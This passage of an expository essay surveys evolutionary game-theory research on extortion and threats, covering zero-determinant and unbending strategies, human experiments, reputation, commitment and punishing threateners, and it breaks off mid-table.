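Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study generous zero-determinant strategies, which reverse the extortioner's demand. A player using one falls short of the mutual-cooperation score by a fixed multiple of the other player's shortfall. For the strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), the multiple is 2. Against a constant defector, the generous player scores 0.78, about 2.2 below the mutual-cooperation score of 3, and the defector scores 1.89, about 1.1 below it.

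A generous player never scores more than its opponent, but it can still make defection unprofitable while bearing most of the loss itself. A lone defector in a generous population gets 1.89, while everyone else gets 3.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no single newcomer has more than a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players, which is the chance it would have by luck alone. When selection is weak, a generous strategy is robust if its multiple is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). This limit is about 1.97 for a population of 100 and approaches 2 as the population grows. Players with a higher multiple accept so much of the loss that others can take advantage of them.

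Stewart and Plotkin simulated a thousand populations of 100 players who all started as extortioners and could switch only to other zero-determinant strategies. The populations evolved from extortion to generosity. When every memory-one strategy was available, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Those strategies are a small share of all strategies, so this does not mean that populations were generous most of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift also did well, although Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that could displace it.

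Generous players count as non-threatening retaliators because they never claim more than an equal share but cooperate less with a player that defects. Their success is therefore not evidence that an agent could survive without retaliating at all.

### How cooperation is lost

Agents that never retaliate are the main danger to a generous population. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes each strategy by the payoff it earns against itself and the slope of the relation it enforces between the two players' payoffs. The slope is positive if the other player can gain only when the player using the strategy also gains. Extortionate and generous strategies have positive slopes, but constant cooperation has a negative slope because others gain by defecting at the cooperator's expense.

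In a large population, selection raises the payoff that agents earn against their own kind if the slope is positive and lowers it if the slope is negative. This produces a cycle. Among constant defectors, extortioners earn the same as everyone else and can become common by drift. Selection then favors agents that make more concessions, until the population is generous and everybody cooperates. Constant cooperators earn the same as generous players, so they can spread by drift. Once constant cooperators are common, defectors can exploit them, and cooperation collapses.

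To test the role of extortioners, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen prevented mutants from adopting strategies close to extortion. Average payoffs fell at every population size they tried, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation. Unlike a constant defector, an agent that demands three quarters of the surplus is willing to cooperate with a target that yields.

The same kind of drift that weakens deterrence in the threat game also erodes cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) shows that this drift is slower in large, varied populations. With 1,000 agents and a mutation rate of 1% per generation, populations reached nearly full cooperation in every version of the game tested where full cooperation was the best outcome. With 100 agents, many populations remained at low payoffs.

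Mutation had opposite effects in small and large populations. In populations of 100, a higher mutation rate shortened the periods of cooperation. In populations of 500 or 1,000, it maintained or lengthened them, up to the point where it overwhelmed selection. Nowak explains that mutation in a large population maintains a diverse community of reciprocators, which slows the drift toward unconditional cooperation. Cooperation then survived even when the helper lost 99.7% as much as the recipient gained. But the results depend on how new strategies arise. In his main simulations, each probability in a new strategy had a two-thirds chance of being set close to either 0 or 1. When mutants drew their probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, few games reached the best outcome.

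A steady supply of new refusers could plausibly also protect a population against threats. However, a few tit-for-tat players among many defectors can start to spread because they lose almost nothing and earn 3 from each other. Refusers lack this advantage, since they gain nothing from meeting each other in the threat game.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) examines repeated public goods games, in which members can contribute to a shared pool. In small groups, extortion helped cooperation emerge and generosity maintained it, as in the two-player game. In large groups, generosity tended to become unstable and selfish strategies took over. The larger the group, the less a single member could influence the others' behavior, whatever its strategy.

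### Threateners that yield to one another

An extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma makes a demand and rejects the same demand from others. Its counterpart in the threat game is the threatening refuser, which averages −2 against its own kind and so does badly once it is common. In large populations, mutual defection between extortioners limits extortion. Threatening yielders instead give in to each other and average 0, as peaceful agents do among themselves, so the population studies provide little evidence that they would do badly.

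Adami and Hintze gave their coercive strategy a tag that let its users recognize and cooperate with one another while treating everyone else as before. Tagged agents then scored 3 against each other and 0.75 against constant defectors. The defectors scored 2 against tagged agents and 1 against each other. Both types were now stable once common, and the tagged agents took over if they started as more than 20% of the population. If the defectors could also recognize and cooperate with their own kind, the tagged agents had to start as more than 69%.

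The same change would make the χ = 3 extortioner far more dangerous to agents that never retaliate. A tagged extortioner would still score 3.73 against constant cooperators, so it could invade them. Once extortioners were common, they would score 3 against each other, while a lone cooperator would score only 1.91. The balance at 4/9 would disappear, and extortioners would replace the cooperators entirely. They would take over a population of win-stay, lose-shift players from a starting share of about 29%, and a population of tit-for-tat players from a starting share of one half.

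Adami and Hintze expect such an advantage to be short-lived, because other agents can evolve to copy the tag and receive the cooperation meant for its owners. Threatening yielders don't need a tag, because they give in to anyone who threatens them and collect from anyone who yields. An impostor would therefore get no special treatment by imitating them.

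## Opponents that make extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson assumed that an extortioner keeps its strategy while its target learns, in which case the target does best to cooperate. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Xingru Chen and Feng Fu instead fix the target's strategy and let the extortioner adjust its extortion factor, χ, to raise its own score. They call a target's strategy unbending if the extortioner does best by lowering χ to 1, an even split.

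### What makes a strategy unbending

An extortioner chooses both χ and the small fraction, 1/26 in the earlier example, that determines how strongly it reacts to each round. A strategy is unbending if, in a long game against any extortioner, changing this fraction affects neither player's score and raising χ always lowers the extortioner's score.

Generous strategies have this property, and the reason is easy to see. With the strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2), a player falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent does. If the extortioner scores 3 − a, the generous player therefore scores 3 − 2a. The extortioner's own rule requires its surplus to be χ times the other's, so

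2 − a = χ(2 − 2a), which gives a = 2(χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

At χ = 1, a is zero and both players score 3. At χ = 3, a is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as χ grows. Each player enforces a relation between the two scores, and only one pair of scores satisfies both relations. When the extortioner demands more, both scores in that pair fall.

Another unbending strategy is the Gambler, which researchers found with an optimization algorithm. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 52% of the time after only the other player defected, never after only it defected, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. The 12% matters because an extortioner is never the first to cooperate after mutual defection.

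*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the Gambler's scores. The table compares these scores with those for yielding and for retaliating in kind.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's score against a constant cooperator | Extortioner's score against tit-for-tat | Extortioner's score against the Gambler | Gambler's own score |
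|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 1 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1 | 1.84 | 1.08 |

Against tit-for-tat, unlike against constant cooperation, an extortioner scores best with an even split, but if it lowers its extortion factor gradually, its score doesn't improve until the factor reaches exactly 1. Against the Gambler, every reduction raises its score. Lowering the factor from 10 to 3 gains it only 0.07 per round, while lowering it from 1.5 to 1 gains it 0.86, so an extortioner that starts with a very high factor at first sees little evidence that lowering it helps.

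Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only in games where a lone defector and a lone cooperator together earn less than two defectors. With the usual payoffs they earn more (5 against 2), and an extortioner's score against win-stay, lose-shift rises with χ. One game that meets the condition gives a lone defector 2 and its partner −3, with 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. In that game, an extortioner with χ = 2 averages −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.23. The extortioner's rule still fixes the ratio between the two scores, but because both are negative, the extortioner loses about twice as much as its opponent.

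### Adaptive learners

*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) pairs an unbending player with many kinds of learner, not just extortioners. The learner responds only to its partner's last move and adjusts its probabilities of cooperating in small steps that raise its payoff. A player who cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b.

Suppose b = 4 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns nothing. The unbending player uses (1, 0.75, 0, 0.3125). The learner never cooperates after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates. If p starts above 1/7, it rises to 1, and the learner plays tit-for-tat and earns 3. If p starts below 1/7, it falls to zero, and the learner always defects. It then earns about 2.2, because its partner still sometimes cooperates. The learner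 would earn more by raising p to 1, but small increases from zero lower its payoff.

An unbending player can avoid this outcome by being less forgiving. In this example, if it cooperated at most 25% of the time after mutual defection, p would rise to 1 from any starting point. Extortioners always end up playing tit-for-tat because their p is above 1/4 in this game. But if b is less than about 1.62 times c, constant defection can be a learner's best reply to some unbending strategies. Generous strategies have neither problem, because every learner they meet comes to cooperate fully with a cooperating partner.

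An unbending player would earn more by giving in to an extortioner that never changes. *Outlearning extortioners* reports, however, that when both players adapt, even an unbending player that learns quickly can bring about fair cooperation, as long as its strategy stays somewhat unbending.

A learner can also discover how to resist extortion if it aims at something other than its own payoff. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) study a learner that mostly tries to narrow the gap between the two players' payoffs when the gap is large, and to raise the sum of the payoffs when the gap is small. With b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When one of them switched to this other learning rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. Selection among learning rules favored selfish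 learning if rules changed about as fast as strategies, but selfish learning became unstable if rules changed more slowly.

### Competition on a lattice

Chen, Geng and colleagues ask how unbending players fare against extortioners that cannot lower their demands. They place 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent is a constant cooperator, an extortioner or a Gambler, and plays its four neighbors. At each step a random agent dies and its neighbors compete to replace it with a copy of themselves. Neighbors with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to succeed. Occasionally a mutant of another type appears.

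Their formulas give these long-run shares:

| Extortion factor | Constant cooperators | Extortioners | Gamblers | Extortioners if there are no Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 23% | 39% | 40% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% | 39% | 44% |
| 10 | 34% | 27% | 39% | 47% |
| No limit | 33% | 28% | 39% | 50% |

At a factor of 1, extortioners are tit-for-tat players and everyone earns 3. Just above 1, their share drops to 21% because they no longer cooperate with each other. Their share recovers as the factor rises, and almost all of the gain comes from the constant cooperators' share.

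The last column overstates the Gamblers' effect, because any third type would take up part of the grid. If the third type were a second group of constant cooperators, the same formulas would give extortioners about 28% at a factor of 4 and 33% in the limit. Only the further fall to 25% and 28% comes from the Gamblers' resistance. These effects are small partly because selection in the model is very weak. In *Outlearning extortioners*, extortioners almost disappeared from a population of 100 under strong selection, with agents meeting at random and several other strategies present.

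At an extortion factor of 4, a single extortioner has a 0.92% chance of taking over a grid of constant cooperators and a 0.71% chance of taking over a grid of Gamblers, compared with 1% by luck alone. A single Gambler takes over a grid of extortioners 1.53% of the time, and a single constant cooperator does so 1.16% of the time. The Gambler earns less per round from an extortioner than the cooperator does (1.22 versus 1.71), but it takes over more often because it holds the extortioner to 1.88 instead of 3.86, and the two compete for the same places on the grid.

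Gamblers hold back the extortioners that constant cooperators support. But constant cooperators can replace Gamblers by drift, just as they can replace generous players, which makes the grid easier for extortioners to invade.

The Gambler can also do more harm than these results suggest, because they assume that nobody makes mistakes. If a Gambler defects once by accident against a constant cooperator, it keeps defecting until the next mistake, earning 5 per round while its partner earns nothing. The generous strategy above would return to cooperation 80% of the time after the same mistake. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) reports that the best of 204 strategies in a tournament cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. An agent that never retaliates may therefore need protection from some strategies that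 resist extortion.

### People against extortionate programs

People resist extortion too, even when it costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing, a tenth of the usual numbers.

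| Program | Students | Program's payoff per round | Student's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 16 | €0.192 | €0.128 |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 14 | €0.208 | €0.165 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 | €0.260 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 | €0.280 |

Both extortionate programs beat the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. Against the strong extortioner, a student who always cooperated would have earned about €0.19 per round, and the program about €0.37. Cooperating 10 percentage points less cost the student about €0.011 per round and the program €0.029.

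Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students just lacked time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, because students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated. More than half of the participants also said that equality had influenced their decisions. McAvoy and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found that selfish learning could not fully explain the students' behavior.

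The programs kept the same strategy throughout, so the students could not get a better deal by resisting. The Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful* suggests that a real extortioner would probably have given in.

People resist extortion less when they know their opponent is a machine and have time to learn how it plays. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested the strong versions of both programs on 256 students, divided into eight groups of 32. The games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and only some of the students were told they were playing a computer. In the 500-round games with informed students, the extortioner averaged 2.94 on the usual scale and the generous program 2.26. The extortioner's average was still slightly below the 3 that both players would have earned by cooperating throughout. By the last 100 rounds, these students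 were cooperating with the extortioner 76% of the time. Extortion did not come out ahead in any of the other three settings.

### What it costs to hold out

In the threat game, a refuser takes the losses needed to deter threats, and everyone else shares the benefit. In a repeated game with one partner, a refuser benefits from any better terms it wins, but only after losing points to get them. Until an extortioner with a factor of 3 adapts, the Gambler earns 1.30 per round, where a constant cooperator would earn 1.91. If the extortioner then switches to an even split, the Gambler earns 3 per round. By holding out for 100 rounds, the Gambler therefore gives up about 61 points, which it needs another 56 rounds of even splits to recover. It would do better to yield if the game ended before then, if it ran out of resources, or if the extortioner never adapted.

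Dartmouth's *What Math Can Teach Us About Standing Up to Bullies* (2023) compares unbending players to workers on strike against a large company that threatens to replace them unless they accept less. But neither player in the model can leave or find another partner. A company that can replace its workers quickly doesn't have to change its terms, and the workers may soon run out of savings. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion readily emerged among people once some had more strategic power than others.

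A refuser's prospects also depend on whether the extortioner can treat each partner differently. If it can, it may offer the Gambler an even split and keep exploiting constant cooperators. If it has to use the same factor with everyone, the scores above imply that it does best with an even split only when at least 53% of its partners are Gamblers. The constant cooperators then get an even split too, although they never resist. With a smaller share of Gamblers, the extortioner can earn more from the cooperators by making very high demands than it loses with the Gamblers.

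### Rewards for beating the partner

Unbending strategies work on extortioners that want a high score, but may not work on one that mainly wants to outscore its partner, since it would lose its lead by accepting an even split.

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested this with 102 students in Germany, who played in pairs for 49 rounds. The payoffs per round were the same as in the 2014 experiment. In some pairs, only one randomly chosen player could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead of the other. In others, either player could win it.

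| | Pairs | Cooperative moves | Rounds of mutual defection | Payoff per player per round, without the €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 15 | 55% | 24% | €0.231 |
| Bonus open to one player | 18 | 35% | 46% | €0.189 |
| Bonus open to either player | 18 | 35% | 45% | €0.190 |

Eighteen players could win the bonus when their partners could not. Ten of them finished far enough ahead to get it, but only two of their partners finished that far ahead.

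Becks and Milinski then picked out 19 players in the bonus groups who had behaved like extortioners, and nine in the other group who had behaved generously. They report that the extortioners earned less than the generous players before the bonus and more after it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the group averages, because they selected the players partly by their results. To count as an extortioner, a player had to finish at least 10% ahead. In the caption to their chart, they also describe the comparison group as the generous players' partners, who by definition had earned more than the generous players.

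The extortioners' partners often defected in response. Unlike the programs, these extortioners could have changed their behavior, but they did not become more cooperative. In the last 19 rounds, they were no more likely than before to answer cooperation with cooperation, and they were less likely to do so when only one player could win the bonus.

The bonus was also large enough to make extortion more profitable against an unbending strategy such as Gambler. Judging by long-run averages, a player who settled for an even split with a Gambler would have earned €14.70 over the 49 rounds. A player who used an extortion factor of 1.2 would have earned only about €11.80, but would have finished just over 10% ahead of the Gambler and collected another €10. Any bonus above about €3 would have made extortion the better choice.

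Very small populations reward relative success too, as did the vending-machine simulation. The formula in *Outlearning extortioners* implies that selection can favor Gamblers over extortioners with a factor of 2 only in populations of at least three agents.

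## When reputation protects refusers and when it helps threateners

A player that holds out against an extortioner may get better terms from it later. In the threat game, two agents may never meet again, so a refuser can recover its losses only if other threateners learn that it refused and leave it alone. But if word also spreads that the threatener punished the refusal, the threatener's next targets may be more likely to give in.

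### Being known to refuse

Suppose a threatener recognizes a refuser with probability q and, when it does, makes no demand. A refuser then loses (1 − q)h on average each time a threatener gets the chance to threaten it, while a yielder still loses d. Refusing is better when

(1 − q)h < d.

With d = 2 and h = 3, q has to be above 1/3. Threateners can fail to recognize some refusers, as long as they recognize them often enough to make up for the extra harm that unrecognized refusers suffer.

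Recognition also saves threateners money. They still collect d from every yielder, but they lose k only when they fail to recognize a refuser, so threatening pays while

(1 − r)d > r(1 − q)k.

| Chance of recognizing a refuser (q) | Refuser's average loss (a yielder loses 2) | Share of refusers that makes threats unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 67% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 75% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 9/10 | 0.3 | 95% |
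| 1 | 0 | none |

Refusers that are easy to recognize therefore protect themselves better but do less to deter threats against others.

These formulas match those for threateners that punish only some of the time, with 1 − q in place of p, so an invasion can again leave more refusers than before. If q is one half and 60% of the population refuses at first, threateners rise to about 37% of the population under the replicator dynamics and then die out, leaving about 93% refusers.

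A drawback of perfect recognition is that threateners never lose anything, because they never threaten a refuser. They therefore always earn at least as much as agents that make no threats, and selection cannot remove them. Once everyone refuses, they make no threats, but they start again as soon as a few yielders appear. Yielders would also face more threats if threateners that spared a refuser could immediately look for someone else. With 80% refusers and perfect recognition, each yielder would then face five times as many.

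### When threateners have to pay for information

A threatener may have to spend time or money to find out how a target has behaved. If a perfectly accurate check reduces its payoff by a, a threatener that checks first earns (1 − r)d − a per opportunity, compared with (1 − r)d − rk for one that threatens everybody. Checking is the best policy when r is between a/k and 1 − a/d. With a = 0.1, that means between 10% and 95% refusers. Below that range, threatening everyone earns more despite occasional losses, and above it, not threatening at all is better.

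Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, study this problem in a game where a challenger can take a resource worth v from its owner. The owner can yield or fight, and a fight costs each of them c on average. The owner loses v by yielding and v + c by fighting, while the challenger gains v if the owner yields and loses c if the owner fights. These are the payoffs of the threat game with d = v, h = v + c and k = c, except that here the owner starts the fight.

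The only evolutionarily stable outcome is that challengers always take and owners always yield. If all owners fight, checking their records is wasted effort, so challengers stop checking and leave owners alone. Yielders can then spread by drift.

But Berger and De Silva find that deterrence can still last when individuals keep switching to whatever strategy currently works best. If yielders become common enough, some challengers start checking records again. This gives owners a reason to fight, and the number of fighters recovers. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, a fight reduced an agent's payoff by 1.5 times the value of the resource, and a check reduced it by a tenth of that value. About 70% of challengers left owners alone without checking, about 20% checked, and there was little taking or fighting.

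In that simulation, challengers could see only how an owner responded the last time someone took from it. An owner that fought once kept its record of fighting until someone took from it again, which might not happen for a long time because challengers that checked the record stayed away.

Longer records made deterrence collapse in a run where challengers could see an owner's last 35 responses. With these payoffs, fighting 40% of the time is just enough to make taking unprofitable. If challengers can estimate how often each owner fights, owners have no reason to fight more than this, so they all end up close to 40%. Checking records then becomes pointless because the owners are so alike. Challengers stop checking, owners that yield come back, and taking becomes profitable again.

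The result depends on owners being able to fight with a chosen probability. If they could only fight always or never, challengers would learn little more from a longer record than from the last response. Still, the result shows that refusers can lose their protection when challengers learn exactly how little resistance to expect.

### Commitments that others can see

A refuser doesn't need a history of refusing if others can recognize its disposition another way. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that this is how people came to reject unfair offers. Suppose two players divide 4 euros, and the responder gets angry enough to reject anything below 2. Rejecting an offer of 1 costs the responder 1 euro, but a proposer who can see the responder's disposition will offer 2. This works even if the two are unrelated and never meet again.

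If proposers could always detect the lowest offer a responder had committed to accept, selection would favor ever higher minimums, because proposers would do best to meet them. Even occasional detection gives a committed responder some advantage, as it does in the threat game. But proposers who can choose their partners will prefer responders who reject less, so a tough bargainer may lose trade, whereas being avoided by threateners only benefits a refuser.

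Experiments partly support the argument. When proposers could see which offers a responder had rejected before, responders demanded more. Some were presumably trying to look tougher than they were, but responders also rejected low offers when nobody would find out. In another experiment, people who saw only photographs of responders could guess which ones had rejected an unfair offer more accurately than chance. Responders also reject fewer unequal offers when a computer generates them or when the proposer had no fairer option, which makes sense if the purpose of rejecting is to influence proposers.

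Akdeniz and van Veelen set aside the question of how evolution made commitments believable. They also note that the ability to commit can do harm. A mafia boss who burns down businesses that pay too little is also committed to rejecting low offers, and the more firmly businesses believe this, the more they pay.

Agents can also commit to keeping promises, even if they never threaten. In a Swedish experiment, one player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other proposed how to divide the money. Letting the investor threaten to reject low offers increased investment, but letting the proposer make promises increased it more. Most proposers who made promises kept them.

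### Being known to punish

In the threat game, a threatener loses 1 when it punishes a refuser and gains 2 when a yielder pays. Punishment therefore breaks even if every two punishments produce one extra payment later. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2007) model a long-lived extortioner that faces a series of short-lived targets. They show that the extortioner can make its threats credible by building a reputation for carrying them out, even if the series is short. In their example, a corrupt judge gives defendants who don't pay bribes harsher sentences than they deserve, so that later defendants will pay.

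Individual reputations also help threateners, because a threatener known to punish gets the benefit of being believed. If targets can't tell threateners apart, its punishment makes everyone's threats more believable, and bluffers benefit without punishing anyone.

A reputation for aggression can also help without any threats. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, added eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game. They see how their next opponent's last contest ended, then play Dove against an animal that won and Hawk against one that lost. Johnstone found that eavesdropping increased violence. Many researchers had expected it to reduce violence by letting animals avoid dangerous opponents, according to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*.

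Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the share of each type. With a prize worth 2 and an injury worth −4, as before, they imply the following:

| | No eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 50% |
| Doves | 50% | 10% |
| Eavesdroppers | – | 40% |
| Contests in which both animals fight | 25% | 44% |
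| Average payoff | 0.5 | 0.125 |

A Hawk won its last contest 69% of the time and a Dove only 6% of the time, so eavesdroppers usually back down from Hawks and almost always attack Doves. As Johnstone explains, winning brings the prize and also makes the next opponent less likely to fight, so it is worth fighting harder. Each eavesdropper benefits from the information, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody could watch.

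Baker and colleagues find that eavesdropping can reduce fighting if animals often meet relatives, but only in a narrow range of cases where the harm from fighting only slightly exceeds the value of the prize and eavesdroppers often misjudge who won. Johnstone's model also leaves out differences in strength. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt added them, so observers can also learn something from a past victory about how well an animal can fight.

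Birds seem to use such information. *Eavesdropping in a territorial songbird communication network* describes an experiment in which territorial birds heard a simulated intruder singing against their neighbors. When the intruder then sang at the listeners, they approached quickly if it had seemed unwilling to escalate and kept their distance if it had seemed willing.

In Johnstone's model, the only peaceful animals are Doves, which also give way when attacked. Eavesdroppers can't learn that an animal starts no fights but will resist if attacked, because the model contains no such animal. Even if it did, eavesdroppers would see only who won, so a refuser that lost a costly fight would look like an easy target.

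### Which side gives way first

A reputation is useful only if the other side can adapt to it. *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) studies a game between a thief, who can steal, and a victim, who can punish the theft. Flexible players learn from experience, which helps them deal with different kinds of opponent. But because punishing lowers the victim's own payoff, a flexible victim may learn to stop before the thief has learned to leave it alone. A victim that always punishes theft does better if the thief is flexible. Thieves can also be the rigid side, stealing no matter what while victims learn to put up with it. Morris and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how the two sides learn, especially on which gives way first.

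An earlier simulation, *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014), gave agents a common learning algorithm and let their inborn likes and dislikes evolve. Agents typically evolved a desire to punish thieves that was too strong for them to unlearn. They also evolved a weaker reluctance to steal, which they quickly overcame when they met someone who didn't punish. People behaved similarly in an experiment. An agent that seems peaceful among punishers may therefore still steal from those who don't punish.

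The threat game has a similar conflict. Suppose a rigid threatener threatens everyone and always punishes refusal, while a flexible threatener leaves known refusers alone. A rigid target never pays, while a flexible target pays known punishers. When two flexible agents meet, each is equally likely to give way. The table gives the threatener's payoff first.

| | Rigid target | Flexible target |
|---|---|---|
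| Rigid threatener | −1, −3 | 2, −2 |
| Flexible threatener | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Agents on either side do better to be rigid if more than half of the other side is flexible, and to be flexible if more than half is rigid. If the two sides form separate populations, one becomes entirely rigid and the other entirely flexible. When both evolve at the same speed, the side that starts with more rigid agents becomes the rigid one, and the other side gives in to it.

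The outcome also depends on who can see whose commitments. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that if agents can read each other's source code, it is unclear whether this benefits threateners or targets. If only one side can predict the other, the side that cannot predict may have the advantage. For example, an AI system that could predict people perfectly would know when a person had made a binding commitment and would have to take it into account. The system could not use its own commitments in the same way, because the person could not read them. This would help a person who commits to a threat as much as one who commits to refusing.

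### Pretending to refuse

An agent could claim that it never pays and then pay when threatened. Such a pretender avoids as many threats as a real refuser and loses only 2 instead of 3 when someone threatens it anyway, so pretenders spread at the expense of refusers. Once more than a third of the agents that claim to refuse would pay, threatening them becomes profitable, and the claim no longer protects anyone. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect an endless struggle between agents that are committed, agents that pretend to be, and agents that try to tell them apart.

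Khan (2025), in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, notes that emotions may be hard to fake, but people can easily lie about their principles. In Khan's account, people therefore keep their commitments mainly because of reputation. A record of past refusals is harder to fake than a claim about one's principles, since the refuser had to risk punishment to earn it. Two friendly agents could still stage a threat and a refusal, so observers also need to know that the threat was real.

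### Fake threateners

Criminals can also exploit someone else's reputation for punishing. Smith and Varese, in *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, model businesses that pay protection money because they fear the Mafia. Their willingness to pay attracts people who pose as Mafiosi but usually don't punish anyone who refuses. Businesses then sometimes refuse to pay, to find out who is real. Real Mafiosi punish some of these businesses to restore their reputation, which makes it worthwhile to pose as a Mafioso again. In this model, violence breaks out only when a business refuses to pay, so it is a sign that the Mafia's control is incomplete.

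*The Extortion Relationship (2016)* simulates this with 1,000 businesses. A business that has just been attacked expects another attack if it refuses to pay. Its estimate of that probability then falls by about 9% at every step without an attack. The monthly payment is 100 and the damage from an attack is 1,000,000, so a business pays as long as it thinks the probability is at least 1 in 10,000. It therefore stays willing to pay for 96 steps after an attack. Payments are due every 30 steps, so an attack secures about three of them, worth 300 in total. When attacks cost the Mafia 1,000 each, it ran out of money and everyone stopped paying.

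When businesses also learned from what happened to their neighbors, the Mafia needed far fewer attacks to keep them paying, because each attack frightened several businesses at once. Better communication among targets can therefore help a threatener, unless the targets also hear about the times when someone refused and nothing happened.

### New names and mistaken records

A refuser with no record loses 3 the first time it refuses a threat, while a yielder would lose 2. If later threateners recognize the refuser half the time, it loses on average 0.5 less than a yielder in each later meeting with a threatener, so it needs two such meetings to recover the extra loss. It never will if it has to take a new name after each meeting. If agents can change names freely, known yielders and threateners caught bluffing can also escape their records. But a threatener with a new name has to convince targets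 again, unless it can join a group they already fear.

Errors in the records weaken the protection that refusers get. Suppose threateners mistake yielders for refusers, and spare them, with probability e. Refusing is then better only if

(1 − q)h < (1 − e)d.

If e is one quarter, q must exceed one half instead of one third. If threateners spare yielders as often as they spare refusers, refusing is never better than yielding, no matter how many threats the errors prevent.

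Records can also be hard to interpret when an agent refuses most threats but pays in a genuine emergency. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* studies cooperation among people who can pass off selfishness as hardship. A norm that excuses hardship works when people are patient and excuses are hard to fake. Otherwise, a rigid norm may be the only kind that survives. By the same reasoning, a refuser may do better to make no exceptions if threateners can't tell an emergency from weakness, but it then has to accept the harm even when paying would be sensible.

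### Which records help which agents

When a threatener punishes a refuser, other threateners learn to avoid the refuser, and other targets learn to pay the threatener. Non-threatening refusers therefore benefit most when threateners check how a target has responded to past threats before they make a demand, while threateners benefit most when targets check how a threatener has responded to past refusals before they decide whether to pay.

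A public record of the whole event may still favor one side. A large supplier that threatens hundreds of small buyers can recover the cost of punishing one buyer from all the others. A buyer that deals only with this supplier benefits from a reputation for refusing only if it leads the supplier to leave the buyer alone in future. A large buyer that faces many small threateners has the advantage instead, because one costly refusal can deter all of them.

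The record should also show who started the conflict, because a list of punishments doesn't distinguish agents that were enforcing a demand from agents that were retaliating for an injury. Fouka and Schläpfer argue in *Culture Clash* that groups can come into conflict when their reputations record different things, for instance when one group judges people by whether they have punished wrongdoers and the other doesn't. A record of who made the threat would separate threateners from retaliators, but in the threat game it would reduce a threatener's income only if other agents acted on it, by avoiding or punishing threateners.

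## Punishing threateners

Refusers deter threats by making them fail, but bystanders can also deter threats by punishing the agents that make them, even when the threats succeed. This third-party punishment could protect a population in which everyone yields to threats, if enough agents are willing to punish.

Let f be the fine for making a threat and s the probability that a threatener has to pay it. Before the fine, a threat brings in (1 − r)d − rk on average, so threatening no longer pays when

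sf > (1 − r)d − rk.

With d = 2 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 2 − 3r. The expected fine, sf, must therefore exceed 0.5 if half the population refuses, and 2, the whole demand, if nobody does. When nobody refuses, a fine of 4 deters threateners only if they receive it for more than half of their threats, and a fine below 2 never deters them.

If an outside authority guarantees the fine, non-threatening agents can spread even when they start out rare. In a population of threatening yielders, each agent gains as much from its own threats as it loses to other threateners, so fines leave it with a net loss of sf/2 per meeting. A non-threatening yielder is never fined but loses 1 per meeting to threateners, so it does better if sf is above 2.

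Now suppose the enforcers belong to the population, nobody refuses, and a threatener is fined once if at least one witness is an enforcer. The table gives the share of enforcers above which threats are unprofitable.

| Fine | One witness | Five witnesses | 25 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
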